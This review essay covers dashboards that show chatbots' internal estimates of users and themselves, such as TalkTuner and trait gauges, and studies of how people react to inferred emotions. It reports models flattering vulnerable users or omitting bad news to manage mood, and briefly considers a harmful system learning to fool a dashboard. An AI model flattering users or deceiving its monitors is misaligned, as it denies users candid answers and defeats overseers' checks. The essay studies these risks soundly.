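Training can also make a model less likely to flatter a vulnerable user. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude's replies before and after post-training to a user who had stopped talking to most people, felt that only the chatbot listened, and asked it not to suggest they spend less time with it. Before post-training, Claude expressed concern but also said it was honoured by the user's trust and wrote of "our special connection". Afterwards, it called the isolation a warning sign and left out the flattery. The effect of post-training depends on what raters and other judges reward, so training on approval risks giving models an incentive to comfort people, but post-training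 does not inevitably do so.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested whether editing a model's estimate of the user's emotion changes how much the model flatters the user or omits information to manage their mood.

In the closest test of this, Sofroniew and colleagues added other-speaker vectors after a plain greeting, and Claude reassured a user who had expressed no fear. This suggests that the estimate can affect the tone of a reply. The experiment could not show an effect on substance, because a reply to a greeting has no bad news to leave out.

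Researchers could run a first test on an open model with existing methods. They could take the posts that Li and colleagues used, tell the model that the user has been lonely, and check that the criticism disappears. They could then remove the other-speaker direction for loneliness from the activations while leaving the sentence in the text. If the criticism returned, and removing a random direction of the same size did not bring it back, the model's estimate of the user's mood would be at least part of the cause. If the criticism did not return, the sentence about loneliness would be affecting the answer in some other way, and a gauge built on that direction would not show users what had changed the answer.

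The result would still need careful interpretation, because other-speaker vectors seem to contain both the feeling and some of the model's reaction to it. Removing the vector for "the user is lonely" might also make the reply less warm, and less warmth alone can reduce sycophancy. The researchers would also have to record the emotion behind the reply and check whether the criticism returned even when that emotion stayed the same.

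## Dashboards that display and edit the user model

### Instruments for chatbots

In a 2023 essay, Viégas and Wattenberg argued that chatbots should have instruments, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. They proposed a panel beside the conversation that would show, in real time, parts of the system's internal state that may not appear in its text. The panel would cover the User Model and what they called the System Model, the network's representation of itself.

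The System Model includes any internal feature related to the chatbot's overall behaviour. For example, developers train language models on novels as well as newspapers, so a model may represent whether it is writing fiction. Someone who asks about a historical event would want to know if it is. Viégas and Wattenberg avoided the term "self-model" because it suggests consciousness.

One of their examples was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a user in a widely reported chat that they had "not been a good user" and described itself as a good chatbot. They conjectured that the system's User Model contained a judgement of the user and its System Model a judgement of itself. If researchers could find the judgement of the user, a dashboard could show a warning light whenever that judgement was negative, like a car's low-fuel light. They speculated that such a light would have helped people avoid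 some of the hostile exchanges with Bing.

The warning light concerns the system's attitude to the user. The essay mentions that a user's mental state could be an important part of the User Model, but it puts more emphasis on basic attributes such as age and nationality. For example, a 53-year-old in London would want to know if the chatbot's fashion advice was meant for a teenager in Cleveland.

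Viégas and Wattenberg didn't want to display everything. A programming assistant might accurately estimate a developer's skill, but showing the estimate would reassure some developers and insult others. They suggested choosing which features to display with an old test for whether to speak: "Is it true? Is it necessary? Is it kind?" For the café owner, "anxious, 70%" could well be true, but it is less clearly necessary because she already knows that she is anxious. She needs to know whether her anxiety has changed the answer, and no existing readout shows that.

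In the first version of their essay, Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledged that they had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a User Model in any large system. In the revised version, *Dashboards for AI* (2025), they cited a working dashboard from their own laboratory and gave more weight to control and regulation. They suggested that measurements that prove useful across many chatbots could become the basis for standards, much as speedometers make speed limits practical.

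The revision also discusses two ways a dashboard might backfire. A malicious user could watch the readings to learn how to push a chatbot into a harmful state, although Viégas and Wattenberg expect the benefits to outweigh this risk. A system that was trying to harm people might also learn to fool the dashboard, or trick users into telling it what the dashboard shows. Viégas and Wattenberg consider this second risk worth investigating and suggest a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions.

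### Why show an estimate that may be wrong

Viégas and Wattenberg argue that chatbots' internal models are fallible and unstable, and that this makes a display of them more important. They draw a comparison with the screen in Tesla cars, which shows a simplified picture of the surrounding traffic. When the car is stopped at a light, other cars on the screen sometimes flicker or jump between lanes. Viégas and Wattenberg find this jarring but useful, because it reminds drivers that the car doesn't perceive the road perfectly. Similarly, if a display suggests that a chatbot is unsure whether the user is an adult or a child, the user can clear up the confusion.

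The argument works best where users can check the display. A Tesla driver can compare it with the view through the windscreen. Chatbot users know their own age and usually have some idea of their mood, though people can be wrong about how they feel. They have no comparable way to check a System Model, which is displayed because the chatbot's text may not reveal it.

Flickering is also informative only if it reflects changes in the chatbot's estimate rather than errors in the probe. In the minimal-pair tests described earlier, adding one emoji changed the predicted mood in half of the pairs. A user who typed a smiley face and saw the gauge jump from "neutral" to "happy" couldn't tell whether the chatbot's estimate had changed or the probe was too sensitive to the emoji.

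Viégas and Wattenberg recommend plain dials and lights over anything lifelike. Dials and lights can show abstract quantities that have no matching facial expression, and they remind people that they are using a machine. Their advice seems especially sensible for mood, because a sympathetic cartoon face could suggest that the chatbot cares about the user.

### TalkTuner

Chen and colleagues built the working dashboard, TalkTuner, in 2024 around LLaMa2Chat-13B, the open chatbot they had probed and steered. Viégas and Wattenberg supervised the project at Harvard. TalkTuner places a panel beside an ordinary chat window and shows the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. Each attribute starts as "unknown". After each turn, the system applies its reading probes and updates the panel. Users can open an attribute to see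 the confidence for each subcategory.

Users can also pin an attribute at a value they choose. The system then steers the model towards that value while it writes, and the user can have it regenerate its last answer for comparison. In the team's demonstration, someone asks for clothing advice, pins "male" and gets more masculine suggestions. As the researchers steered the model further towards an upper-class user, it recommended more expensive New York apartments and cars.

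In their 2025 follow-up, Chen and colleagues reported that editing the user model had the same effect on a chatbot's output as giving it the information in the prompt. Pinning "college graduate" is therefore much like typing "I went to college", but a pin may last longer because the dashboard can apply it again for every answer. A typed statement can lose its influence. In tests by Neplenbroek and colleagues, questions about clothing design led Gemma 2 to treat a man as a woman even though he had stated his gender.

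TalkTuner uses reading probes to produce the percentages it displays and a separate set of control probes to steer the model. Garg found that the control probes were worse at reading all four attributes than a classifier that only counted words and characters. A pinned value on the panel is therefore a setting, like the target temperature on a thermostat, and the user has to check the model's answer to see whether the pin worked.

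TalkTuner doesn't display an estimate of the user's mood, and its user study didn't measure how people react to seeing estimates of their feelings. An article from the Berkman Klein Center, *black box* (2025), incorrectly lists race among the attributes on the dashboard.

### The TalkTuner user study

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner with 19 participants, most of them highly educated. The participants used three versions of the interface for three tasks. One version was an ordinary chat window, another also showed the readings, and the third showed them and let users change them.

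The readings improved as conversations went on, and after six turns they were right 78% of the time on average for age, gender and education. That figure comes from at most 57 readings, three for each person, so it could easily have been ten percentage points higher or lower with another 19 people. The make-up of the group probably also raised it, since a program that labelled everyone a college graduate would have done well on education. Eight participants said they were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that it was so accurate.

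The dashboard was also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). Both figures are well below 78%, so they presumably include readings from earlier in the conversations. The gap is consistent with later work that found a male default in other models' gender probes. If the dashboard classifies users as male by default, women have to provide more evidence before it classifies them correctly.

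Eleven participants enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it in future, nine called it engaging or interesting, and seven said it made the chatbot more transparent. Seven worried about privacy, and five were uncomfortable with seeing or controlling what the system inferred about them. One participant pointed out that a person with little money might dislike having to set their own status to "low". This is a drawback of pinning, because users have to classify themselves to correct the system's estimate.

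The controls helped participants find biases in the chatbot's answers. When one participant lowered the user model's socioeconomic status, the chatbot shortened a planned trip to the Maldives without being asked. Participants also noticed that it gave women less detailed answers than men. These biases are hard to notice in a single conversation because each answer might seem reasonable until someone compares it with the answer another kind of user gets.

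Comparing a chatbot's answers before and after pinning an attribute in the user model can mislead. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so a regenerated answer can differ from the first even if the pin does nothing. Suppose a chatbot includes a particular warning in 60% of its answers, whatever is pinned. There is a 24% chance (0.4 × 0.6) that the first answer omits the warning and the second includes it, and the user might then think the pin caused the change. Regenerating each version several times would largely solve this problem, but few users would have the patience to do it.

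Participants trusted the chatbot more when the readings were accurate, and often trusted it less when they discovered stereotyped behaviour. The loss of trust seems justified, but the gain is harder to defend, because an accurate estimate of the user is not a reason to trust the advice. For example, a chatbot can correctly identify a user as a woman and then give her a worse answer because of it.

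A study of 19 people can show that ordinary users can operate such a dashboard and that some will find real problems with it, but not how common their reactions are. The 11 people who enjoyed TalkTuner are 58% of the sample, but even if the participants had been a random sample of chatbot users, the 95% confidence interval would run from about a third to four fifths. Chen and colleagues also recorded only opinions and discoveries, and did not test whether the dashboard led people to make better decisions or reject more bad advice.

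Some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who tried the dashboard and wrote about it for *The Atlantic*, remarked on how weird it is to watch the dials turn (Slashdot, *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing*). People might pay much less attention to the dials after a month.

### Gauges for the chatbot's own traits

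Later dashboards for ordinary users have mostly displayed the System Model. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a tool for people who design their own chatbots by writing a system prompt. The tool reads the model's activations at the end of that prompt and predicts how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic the chatbot will be. It shows the predictions as a sunburst, a circular chart in which stronger traits extend further from the centre. In a study with 80 people, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The display increased their trust but didn't change how they revised their designs.

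The same team then extended the display to whole conversations. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM Behavioral Drift*, measured six traits in Llama-3.1-8B: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. To get the vector for sycophancy, for example, they averaged the activations over sycophantic replies and subtracted the average over honest ones. After each user message, they took the activations *a* at its last token and calculated how far they extend along the trait's vector *v*:

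$$s=\frac{a\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

If *v* = (3, 4) and *a* = (6, 3), the score is (18 + 12) / 25 = 1.2, so the activations extend 1.2 times the length of *v* in the direction of *v*. The researchers then rescaled the scores using the highest and lowest values from simulated conversations, so that users could compare traits. The reading comes from the last token before the reply, so the panel can update before the chatbot starts to write.

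The interface shows the current scores as a sunburst chart, with a panel below that tracks one trait over the whole conversation. When a trait changes sharply, the interface marks the message that triggered the change. Clicking an earlier point in the history scrolls the chat to the matching message and restores the sunburst from that turn.

Karny and colleagues tested the interface with 246 people. Everyone first talked with the chatbot for ten minutes without seeing any readings. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see no readings, a fixed sunburst based on the system prompt, or the full display during a second conversation. Participants rated the chatbot on all six traits before and after each conversation, and the researchers measured how far the ratings were from the scores.

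Both displays brought the ratings modestly closer to the scores (d = −0.36, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one). The full display did somewhat better than the fixed one (d = −0.32) when the researchers compared final ratings with the average score over the conversation, but it had no significant advantage on their other measures. People who never saw readings became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, although their accuracy did not justify this.

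One problem is that the study showed participants the same scores it used as the correct answers when judging their ratings. One participant looked at the display but preferred to judge a role-playing chatbot by its text, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The displayed score had been negative on every turn, so the study counted this rating as a large error. Another participant followed the changes in the displayed score and gave a rating close to it, which the study counted as a success.

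The first participant may have been right. Karny and colleagues had checked that the scores closely followed the trait levels they requested in artificial system prompts, with R² of at least 0.90 for every trait, but that doesn't establish that a negative score during a chat about audiobooks means the reply lacks empathy. The researchers point out that participants had to judge the entire conversation and couldn't simply copy a reading. Seeing a gauge may still move people's ratings closer to it, whether or not it is right. Ratings of the same transcripts by people who had not seen the display would be a better standard.

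Of the six traits, sycophancy is the most relevant to mood management, and its score was the hardest to raise. Simulated messages written to elicit empathy raised the ordinary assistant's empathy score by 0.66 on average, but messages written to elicit sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Perhaps the messages didn't make the model flatter the user, or the gauge didn't register the flattery. Anyone relying on the display to detect sycophancy would need to know which explanation is correct.

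### Latent Mirror

Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, surveyed 11 interfaces that let people inspect or change a neural network's internals. They classed only TalkTuner and the two sunburst displays as suitable for ordinary users. TalkTuner was the only one of the 11 that displayed information about the user.

Huang and colleagues also imagined a successor called Latent Mirror, which would cover months or years of interactions. In their example, a user notices that an assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and short walks. Latent Mirror traces the pattern to an inferred chronic illness and shows the passage that led to the inference, where the user once mentioned a symptom in passing. The user can then suppress the inference and see whether the suggestions change. The user information that Latent Mirror would display includes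 "emotional cues", along with goals, preferences and patterns of interaction.

Latent Mirror is a concept that nobody has built. It would improve on TalkTuner by showing users the evidence for an estimate, so that they could dispute it. "Anxious, because you wrote that you have barely slept" is much easier to correct than "anxious, 70%". But a language model computes its activations anew for each text, so an inference that lasts for months must come from stored text or from something in the user's messages that leads the model to make it again. Suppressing the inference in one conversation wouldn't remove its cause, so the software would have to keep applying the correction.

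Huang and colleagues also argue that users should have rights to see, correct, delete and transfer what a model infers about them, because a detailed record of things users never stated would be valuable to advertisers. They warn against displays of what a model "believes" or "wants", since this wording encourages people to mistake statistical patterns for intentions. A mood gauge could easily have this problem, because "the chatbot thinks you are sad" is the most natural way to label it.

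### The search for a working mood gauge

*What gives you away*, the minimal-pair study, used a mood probe alongside four demographic ones. It tested how the mood probe responded to edited messages, not how people responded to seeing the results. The probe's origin is unclear. The paper describes the probes as "inherited" and credits Chen and colleagues, but their published system had no mood probe. It also mentions separate research into how the mood probe works, without naming a project or the data used to train the probe.

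The closest thing to a mood display is a research tool called traitinterp. According to *I used this repo to partially replicate Anthropic's emotion*, the tool can extract 171 emotion vectors from an open model with the method that Sofroniew and colleagues used on Claude. Its live chat page can show readings for every token as the model writes, and has sliders that change the model's traits starting with the next message. Anyone with some technical skill and enough computing power could therefore watch a reading for "afraid" during their own conversation.

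Traitinterp displays emotions, but it is for researchers, and during a reply its vectors would mostly show the chatbot's tone, not the user's mood. TalkTuner displays user attributes other than mood. No published study appears to have shown ordinary users their own mood as read from a chatbot's activations.

### Labels or a scale

A mood gauge could display labels such as "afraid" and "ashamed", or a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Labels would tell users more, but they are easier to get wrong, and the gauge could show only the emotions it had labels for.

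As a compromise, the gauge could use expandable categories like TalkTuner's. It would show "unpleasant" by default, and users could open it to see how the estimate is divided among fear, anger and sadness. If the readings for these emotions were nearly equal, it would stay at "unpleasant" to avoid appearing more precise than it is. Users who didn't want a machine to name their feelings could leave it closed.

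### The current moment or an average

*Aura* (2026), which describes a system that adapts its answers to users' emotions, draws on a distinction in psychology between emotional expressions, which observers can see in a particular context, and affective states, which are hidden and develop over time. A reading at one token is closer to an emotional expression, but users will probably think a gauge labelled "your mood" shows their affective state.

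A designer could smooth the readings so that the gauge doesn't jump around. A common method combines each new reading *r* with the previous value on the display, *m*:

$$m_t=\alpha\, r_t+(1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

Suppose the café owner's first message gives a reading of 0.9 for fear, and her next three, about the lease, give 0.1 each. An unsmoothed gauge would show 0.9 and then 0.1. A gauge smoothed with α = 0.5 would show 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The smoothed gauge looks more like a mood fading, but the designer chose the rate of fading, and the model's activations never gave a reading of 0.3.

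The dashboard is supposed to show the chatbot's estimate, including its faults. Even without smoothing, the estimate can lag behind events, as the age readings did in *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* when a new user took over unannounced. If a mood gauge shows a similar delay, the user should be able to see it, because the chatbot may still be responding to how upset the user was ten minutes ago. Smoothing would add another delay, and the user couldn't tell the two apart.

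A better solution is to show unsmoothed readings with their history, as Karny and colleagues did. The café owner could then see that her fear reading peaked when she mentioned her nerves and has stayed low since. Their automatic markers for large changes would need adjusting for mood, though, because emojis might otherwise trigger them repeatedly.

### Whose emotion to show

In Anthropic's emotion study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion readings just before the reply barely correlated with those for the user's message (r = 0.11). *I used this repo to partially replicate Anthropic's emotion* reports a correlation of 0.63 in Llama 3.3 70B, although most of the replication's other results were similar to Anthropic's. Llama might represent the user's emotion for longer, or the mood of its replies might be closer to the user's. Either way, a reading position that works tolerably in one model may fail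 in another, so designers would have to validate the gauge again for each new model.

An emotion estimate can also reflect the subject of the conversation instead of the user's mood. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) reports this error in language models that inferred emotions from people's words. If participants used words such as "scared" when telling a story about the past, the models tended to classify their current state as negative, even if they finished the conversation at ease. A gauge based on activations could make the same error, because emotion vectors respond to frightening topics as well as to a person's fear.

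Separate readings for the user's message and the coming reply would be more accurate than a single reading, and more useful for detecting mood management. If the café owner saw "message: fear" beside "reply: reassurance rising, honesty falling", she would have a reason to ask what the chatbot had left out. Such a display would combine the User Model with the System Model, as Viégas and Wattenberg proposed. However, the sycophancy score's weak response suggests that the System Model part is not ready.

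### How to show uncertainty

Users can read a percentage on the display as the chance that the gauge is right only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the users it rates "anxious, 70%" are anxious. To check this, researchers would need real conversations in which people reported their feelings at the time. Holmov and colleagues found that probes for user attributes in general transfer poorly to natural chats when trained on explicit cues, so good calibration on invented conversations would be weak evidence of good calibration on real ones.

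The default estimate also needs to be visible, as it does for gender. If a gauge reads 60% for "anxious" after a neutral message, a later reading of 70% means that the user's words raised the odds only from 1.5 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, a factor of about 1.6. The label "slightly more anxious than the usual starting point" would be clumsier than "70% anxious" but would reflect the evidence much more accurately.

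TalkTuner's "unknown" label is worth keeping throughout the conversation, not just at the start. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water gives almost no sign of how they feel, so a gauge that can only show "calm" or "anxious" will display an emotion with little evidence for it. To show "unknown" in such cases, the probe would need a "no information" class like the one Neplenbroek and colleagues used.

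### What pinning "calm" should do

Pinning is straightforward for age, because a user who pins "adult" wants answers suitable for an adult. A button marked "calm" could mean at least three different things:

| What the café owner might want | What the system would have to change | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An answer written as if she were calm | The estimate of her mood | She might lose the kind opening or advice that suits a nervous person |
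| A chatbot that sounds calm | The emotion behind the reply | The reply might become more sycophantic |
| Help with calming down | The purpose of the reply | The chatbot might leave out the bad news about her savings |

Anyone worried about covert mood management would want the first. The second is the easiest to build, because vectors for the emotion behind a reply already exist and steer it strongly. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding Claude's "calm" vector made it more sycophantic. A user who pressed the button hoping for a more candid answer might therefore get a less candid one, even though the panel displayed "calm" as she had asked.

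Even a pin that changed only the estimate of the user would need limits. In the Tylenol example, the "terrified" reading rose with the dose although the user felt great. If the system kept the estimate at "calm" by suppressing everything related to fear, it might also weaken the model's response to an overdose. Designers would have to test the pin on dangerous requests to check that the model still warns users.

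A more modest control would keep the original answer and offer a second one, labelled something like "how the chatbot answers when it takes you to be calm". The café owner could then compare the two for differences in substance, preferably over several attempts, without having to say she is calm when she isn't. If the sentence about her savings appeared only in the second answer, she would know to ask about them before Friday.

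## How people react when shown inferences about their feelings

Without a user study of a mood gauge based on a language model's activations, the best evidence about how people would react to one comes from studies of systems that infer feelings from people's words or from sensors on their bodies. These studies can show how people respond to a machine's guess about their feelings, but not whether an estimate inside a chatbot changed its answer, because none of the systems reads a language model's internal state.

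### From a sick note to work pressure

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool called the Reflective Layer, which shows people what a language model could infer from their past ChatGPT conversations. In the researchers' example, a user asks for help editing a note to her manager requesting sick leave. She mentions that she woke up with a fever again and that she can still send a client handoff that night. The tool processes her messages in stages:

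| Stage | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Observation | She wants help with a sick-leave note, has a recurring fever and offers to send the handoff |
| Inference | She may feel work pressure while sick |
| Confidence | 78% |
| Sensitivity | 84% |

Observations are facts from the messages, and each is linked to its source. Inferences go beyond what the user wrote, and the tool sorts them into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. A language model scores each inference's sensitivity based on the type of information, the setting in which the user shared it, what people would normally expect there, and the harm that disclosure could do. The sick-leave inference scores highly because a practical writing request revealed something about her health and stress. The tool uses the score to choose which inferences to show first, and the researchers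 don't treat it as a correct measure of privacy.

The Reflective Layer analyses exported text separately and does not read ChatGPT's activations. Monteiro and colleagues say they can't determine whether a commercial chatbot would form or use the same inferences. ChatGPT could have edited the sick note without representing any work pressure.

### What people accepted and rejected

Monteiro and colleagues recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, most of whom used chatbots daily and knew a lot about AI. The participants spent about 15 minutes exploring the inferences from their own histories. Each then picked one inference that stood out to them in every category, and rated those plus the most sensitive one they had not picked. One person had only 11 to rate, so participants rated 215 inferences in total. They scored each from 1 to 5 for accuracy, personal significance, usefulness,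 intrusiveness, surprise and comfort. The researchers then interviewed the participants and had them sketch who should have access to what.

Most reactions were positive. The average comfort rating was 4.0, and participants reported much more interest (4.3) than upset (1.7). But 14 of the 18 participants gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when the inferences also surprised them. Average comfort was 4.8 for the 82 inferences that people found least intrusive and least surprising, 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected, and 1.7 for the 23 that were both intrusive and surprising. One participant saw an inference that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected anyone to be able to work it out from her conversations.

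Anyone building a mood gauge faces a conflict, because detecting a feeling the user has hidden is more technically impressive but probably makes the reading more unpleasant to see. The café owner wrote that she felt sick with nerves, so a reading of "anxious" would hardly surprise her. It would probably have bothered her more if she had hidden her nerves.

Participants responded better to accurate inferences but did not welcome all of them. They considered 166 of the 215 inferences accurate, but thought 23 of those 166 were not worth the system having. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember family or emotional matters. Fifteen accurate inferences made participants uncomfortable, and these tended to concern emotionally sensitive topics, identity details that could expose someone to discrimination, or unpublished research. Another 22 inferences were both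 uncomfortable and inaccurate. In one of these, the tool treated a detail from a job description that the participant had pasted in as a fact about the participant.

We can't generalize much from these proportions to all chatbot users, because the sample was small, everyone in it was willing to upload their chat history, and the researchers chose half of the inferences for their sensitivity. The tool also looks for fairly lasting characteristics, and mood was not one of its categories. Still, the study shows that a correct inference about feelings can be unwelcome, which accuracy tests of a mood gauge would not detect.

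### The controls people wanted

Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences and restrict how accurate ones were used. One person wanted to reply "chat, you're wrong" after the tool treated a single request as a habit. Others wanted inferences to expire when a task ended, which would suit inferences about moods particularly well. Participants also used the links to their original messages to check whether the tool had misread the context or made something up, so people need to see the evidence to make sensible corrections.

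Who would use an inference mattered a great deal:

| Use of the inference | Average comfort, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The AI platform improves future conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers choose relevant ads | 2.58 |
| Outside tools take actions for the user | 2.34 |

Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose. The wording may also have mattered. One participant found visible recommendations less intrusive than a chatbot changing how it talks to you, and said of such changes, "I think that's when it gets creepy". The phrase "improving future conversations" could easily include such changes. People might have been much less comfortable with the platform if the question had asked about a chatbot that leaves out bad news when they seem upset.

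Monteiro and colleagues propose letting users accept or reject an inference when the system first makes it, and later correct it, restrict it or let it expire. Users could also approve each outside use separately. The researchers acknowledge that constant requests for permission could become a burden. Mood can change with every message, so approving each new inference about it would be too burdensome.

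People who want emotional support may welcome more inference about their feelings. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), Zheng, Gui and colleagues asked 22 people with moderate to high social loneliness to build their own chatbots on a website, ChatLab, and use them for seven to ten days. Participants described themselves and the chatbot personality they wanted, and could choose a voice and an avatar. ChatLab didn't read the language model's internal state or display anyone's mood. In later interviews and design exercises, participants suggested that a chatbot could learn about them from their online activity, surroundings and emotional states. They also wanted adjustable memory, control over past conversations, and help customising the chatbot.

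Some of the users had built chatbots to help them confront sources of stress rather than to soothe them, so a system that detected their distress and avoided the painful subject would have failed them. The users also had not tried the emotional tracking they asked for, and people's views of a mood display can change once they use it.

### Mistaking a random meter for a mood reading

Participants in the Reflective Layer study judged for themselves which inferences were accurate, as users of a mood gauge would have to. An older experiment suggests that people can be too willing to accept such inferences. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked 12 people to write about three events that had affected them emotionally, while a gauge above the text box, called the E-meter, moved as they typed. The researchers told them that an algorithm was assessing how positive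 or negative their writing was, but the gauge responded at random to words of more than four characters, with a slight drift in one direction.

The median participant rated the meter "slightly accurate". One participant typed "father" and "trust", saw the meter rise both times and assumed it had recognised pleasant words. Another excused a poor reading by saying, "I did not give it enough to work with". Three participants wrote as if the meter might detect real feelings that their words didn't show.

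If people's writing is clearly positive or negative, a random drift will match about half of them by chance. The experiment also had only 12 participants, four of whom were contacts of the researchers and had helped refine the system. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how often people would believe a false mood reading. But a company that asked users whether its mood gauge seemed accurate could get encouraging answers even if the gauge didn't work.

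### When an explanation helps

For later studies, Springer and Whittaker gave the E-meter a real, though crude, way of estimating mood. They calculated how strongly each of 600 words predicted a good or bad mood, using 6,249 short diary entries from 164 people who had also rated their moods. The meter combined these word scores into a rating from 0 to 100, with an average error of about 16 points. It worked directly on the user's text, not on a language model's activations.

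*I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) tested whether it helped to show people how their score was calculated. Forty-one online workers wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. Some saw only the meter, while the others also saw words highlighted from green to red according to each word's score. Afterwards, everyone rated on a seven-point scale how positive their writing was, how positive the meter had judged it to be, and how accurate the meter was.

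Let *g* be the gap between a person's rating of the writing and the meter's. The researchers' regression predicts these accuracy ratings:

$$\text{gauge only: } 6.99-1.74g \qquad\qquad \text{with coloured words: } 5.59-0.68g$$

| Gap between the user's and the meter's rating | Gauge only | With coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

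The coloured words made the meter seem less accurate when it agreed with the user and more accurate when it clearly disagreed. The predicted effect reverses when the meter and the user differ by 1.3 points, though that figure is approximate. The sample was small, and two of the published standard errors don't fit the p-values beside them.

Participants' comments help explain the pattern. When the overall score looked right, the colours exposed mistakes people would not otherwise have noticed. One user had written "I was not thrilled", and the meter had counted "thrilled" as very positive. When the score looked wrong, the colours at least showed the meter was responding to words. Without them, some people suspected it was measuring their typing speed.

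Springer and Whittaker were studying users' confidence in the system. In *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), a shorter report on the same experiment, they suggest that a system could explain a reading only when it detects that the reading has surprised the user. That might preserve confidence, but it would be a bad rule for a dashboard meant to expose errors, because it would make wrong readings look more credible and hide the flaws behind readings that happened to be right.

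People's preferences before using a display are also a poor guide to what they prefer afterwards. In *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 74 people saw demonstrations of both versions of the E-meter and expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. After trying both, 37 preferred the coloured words and 37 preferred the plain gauge. About a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge said, wrongly, that it took the context of their writing into account. Both versions used the same word scores, but hiding how the meter worked had made it seem more sophisticated.

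Springer and Whittaker recommend a button that reveals the explanation in stages. The first press would show a sentence about the method, the next would show the few words that mattered most, and further presses would add more detail. This could also work for a mood gauge based on a language model's activations, but the explanation would be harder to produce. The E-meter adds up word scores, so colouring the words shows almost everything it does. An activation-based reading also depends on how the model combined the words, so highlighting a few of them could make the reading seem simpler than it is.

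### When the display changes the feeling

A wrong estimate of a user's mood, unlike a wrong estimate of their age, might become partly true once the user sees it. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Victoria Hollis and colleagues studied this with 64 people and a sensor that measured skin conductance, which changes as people sweat. The data therefore came from people's bodies, not from a language model's internal state. The researchers compared three ways of presenting the data: as a sign of being "stressed", as a sign of being "alert and engaged", or with no interpretation.

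The labels significantly influenced the emotions participants perceived in themselves. People described ways of testing the system but still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgement because they believed it had privileged information about their feelings. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected automatic tracking to measure their emotions objectively.

Skin conductance rises with excitement as well as stress, which leaves people a lot of room to interpret a reading. A gauge that could reliably distinguish pleasant from unpleasant feelings might leave less room, but whether it showed "afraid" or "ashamed" could still influence how someone interprets a general feeling of unease. If people report a different feeling after seeing the display, they may feel different, or they may only have adopted the display's word for the same feeling.

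A direct replication from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find. *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment* (Patchitt, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence that false signals about the body can bias emotional judgements. The feedback was a physical sensation, which may affect people quite differently from a label on a screen, and it did not come from a language model. *Emotion Self-Monitoring in Agile Retrospectives* (Grassi, Lanubile and colleagues, 2026) is a replication, but it examines whether software teams hold better review meetings when they can see charts of their emotions, based on sensors and self-reports. Some evidence therefore supports the claim that a displayed emotion changes the emotion people report, but the size of the effect for a chatbot's mood gauge is unknown.

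An accurate inference can also upset someone. One participant in the Reflective Layer study saw an inference about how she had persevered while studying and caring for someone. She said it was "bringing back memories of those struggles", and she later reported distress as well as interest. If she had then messaged a chatbot with a mood gauge, the gauge could have detected distress that the inference had caused.

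Seventeen of the 41 people in the E-meter experiment said they had changed their writing to influence the meter. With a chatbot, such changes could affect the answer, because someone who deletes a worried sentence to change the gauge's reading also removes information from the prompt.

These effects make a mood gauge difficult to validate. Suppose the café owner would rate her anxiety at 5 out of 10, but the gauge shows 9, and seeing that number moves her rating to 6. The gauge's apparent error falls from 4 points to 3, although the gauge is no more accurate. Researchers would need to ask people how they feel before showing them the reading. They would also need a group that never sees any readings, because earlier readings could influence how people feel later in the conversation.

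Some designers want displays to change how people feel or behave. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) describes a dashboard that shows social media users their own and other people's emotions to encourage healthier discussions. It monitors online conversations, not a language model's activations. Hollis and colleagues also suggest that future systems could use framing effects. A reassuring label might help someone nervous before an exam, but a company could also use a mood gauge to keep customers content without changing the chatbot's answers.

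### No settled mood to check against

Springer and Whittaker chose emotion for their experiments partly because "only the user has the ground truth of their emotions". This assumption is a reasonable starting point because users know things about their feelings that nobody else can observe. It is less reliable if seeing the display can change the user's answer, and people can be unsure how they feel even without a display.

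*Speejis* (2025) describes a system that adds emojis and coloured waveforms to voice messages according to the emotion it detects in a person's speech. It does not read a language model's internal state. One participant noticed that the system kept interpreting them as sad. They thought this made sense given how they speak, but said, "that is not my feeling". They may have sounded sad without feeling sad. The study's discussions led to the idea that users should sometimes be able to define what they intend to convey, even when the AI has recognised their tone correctly.

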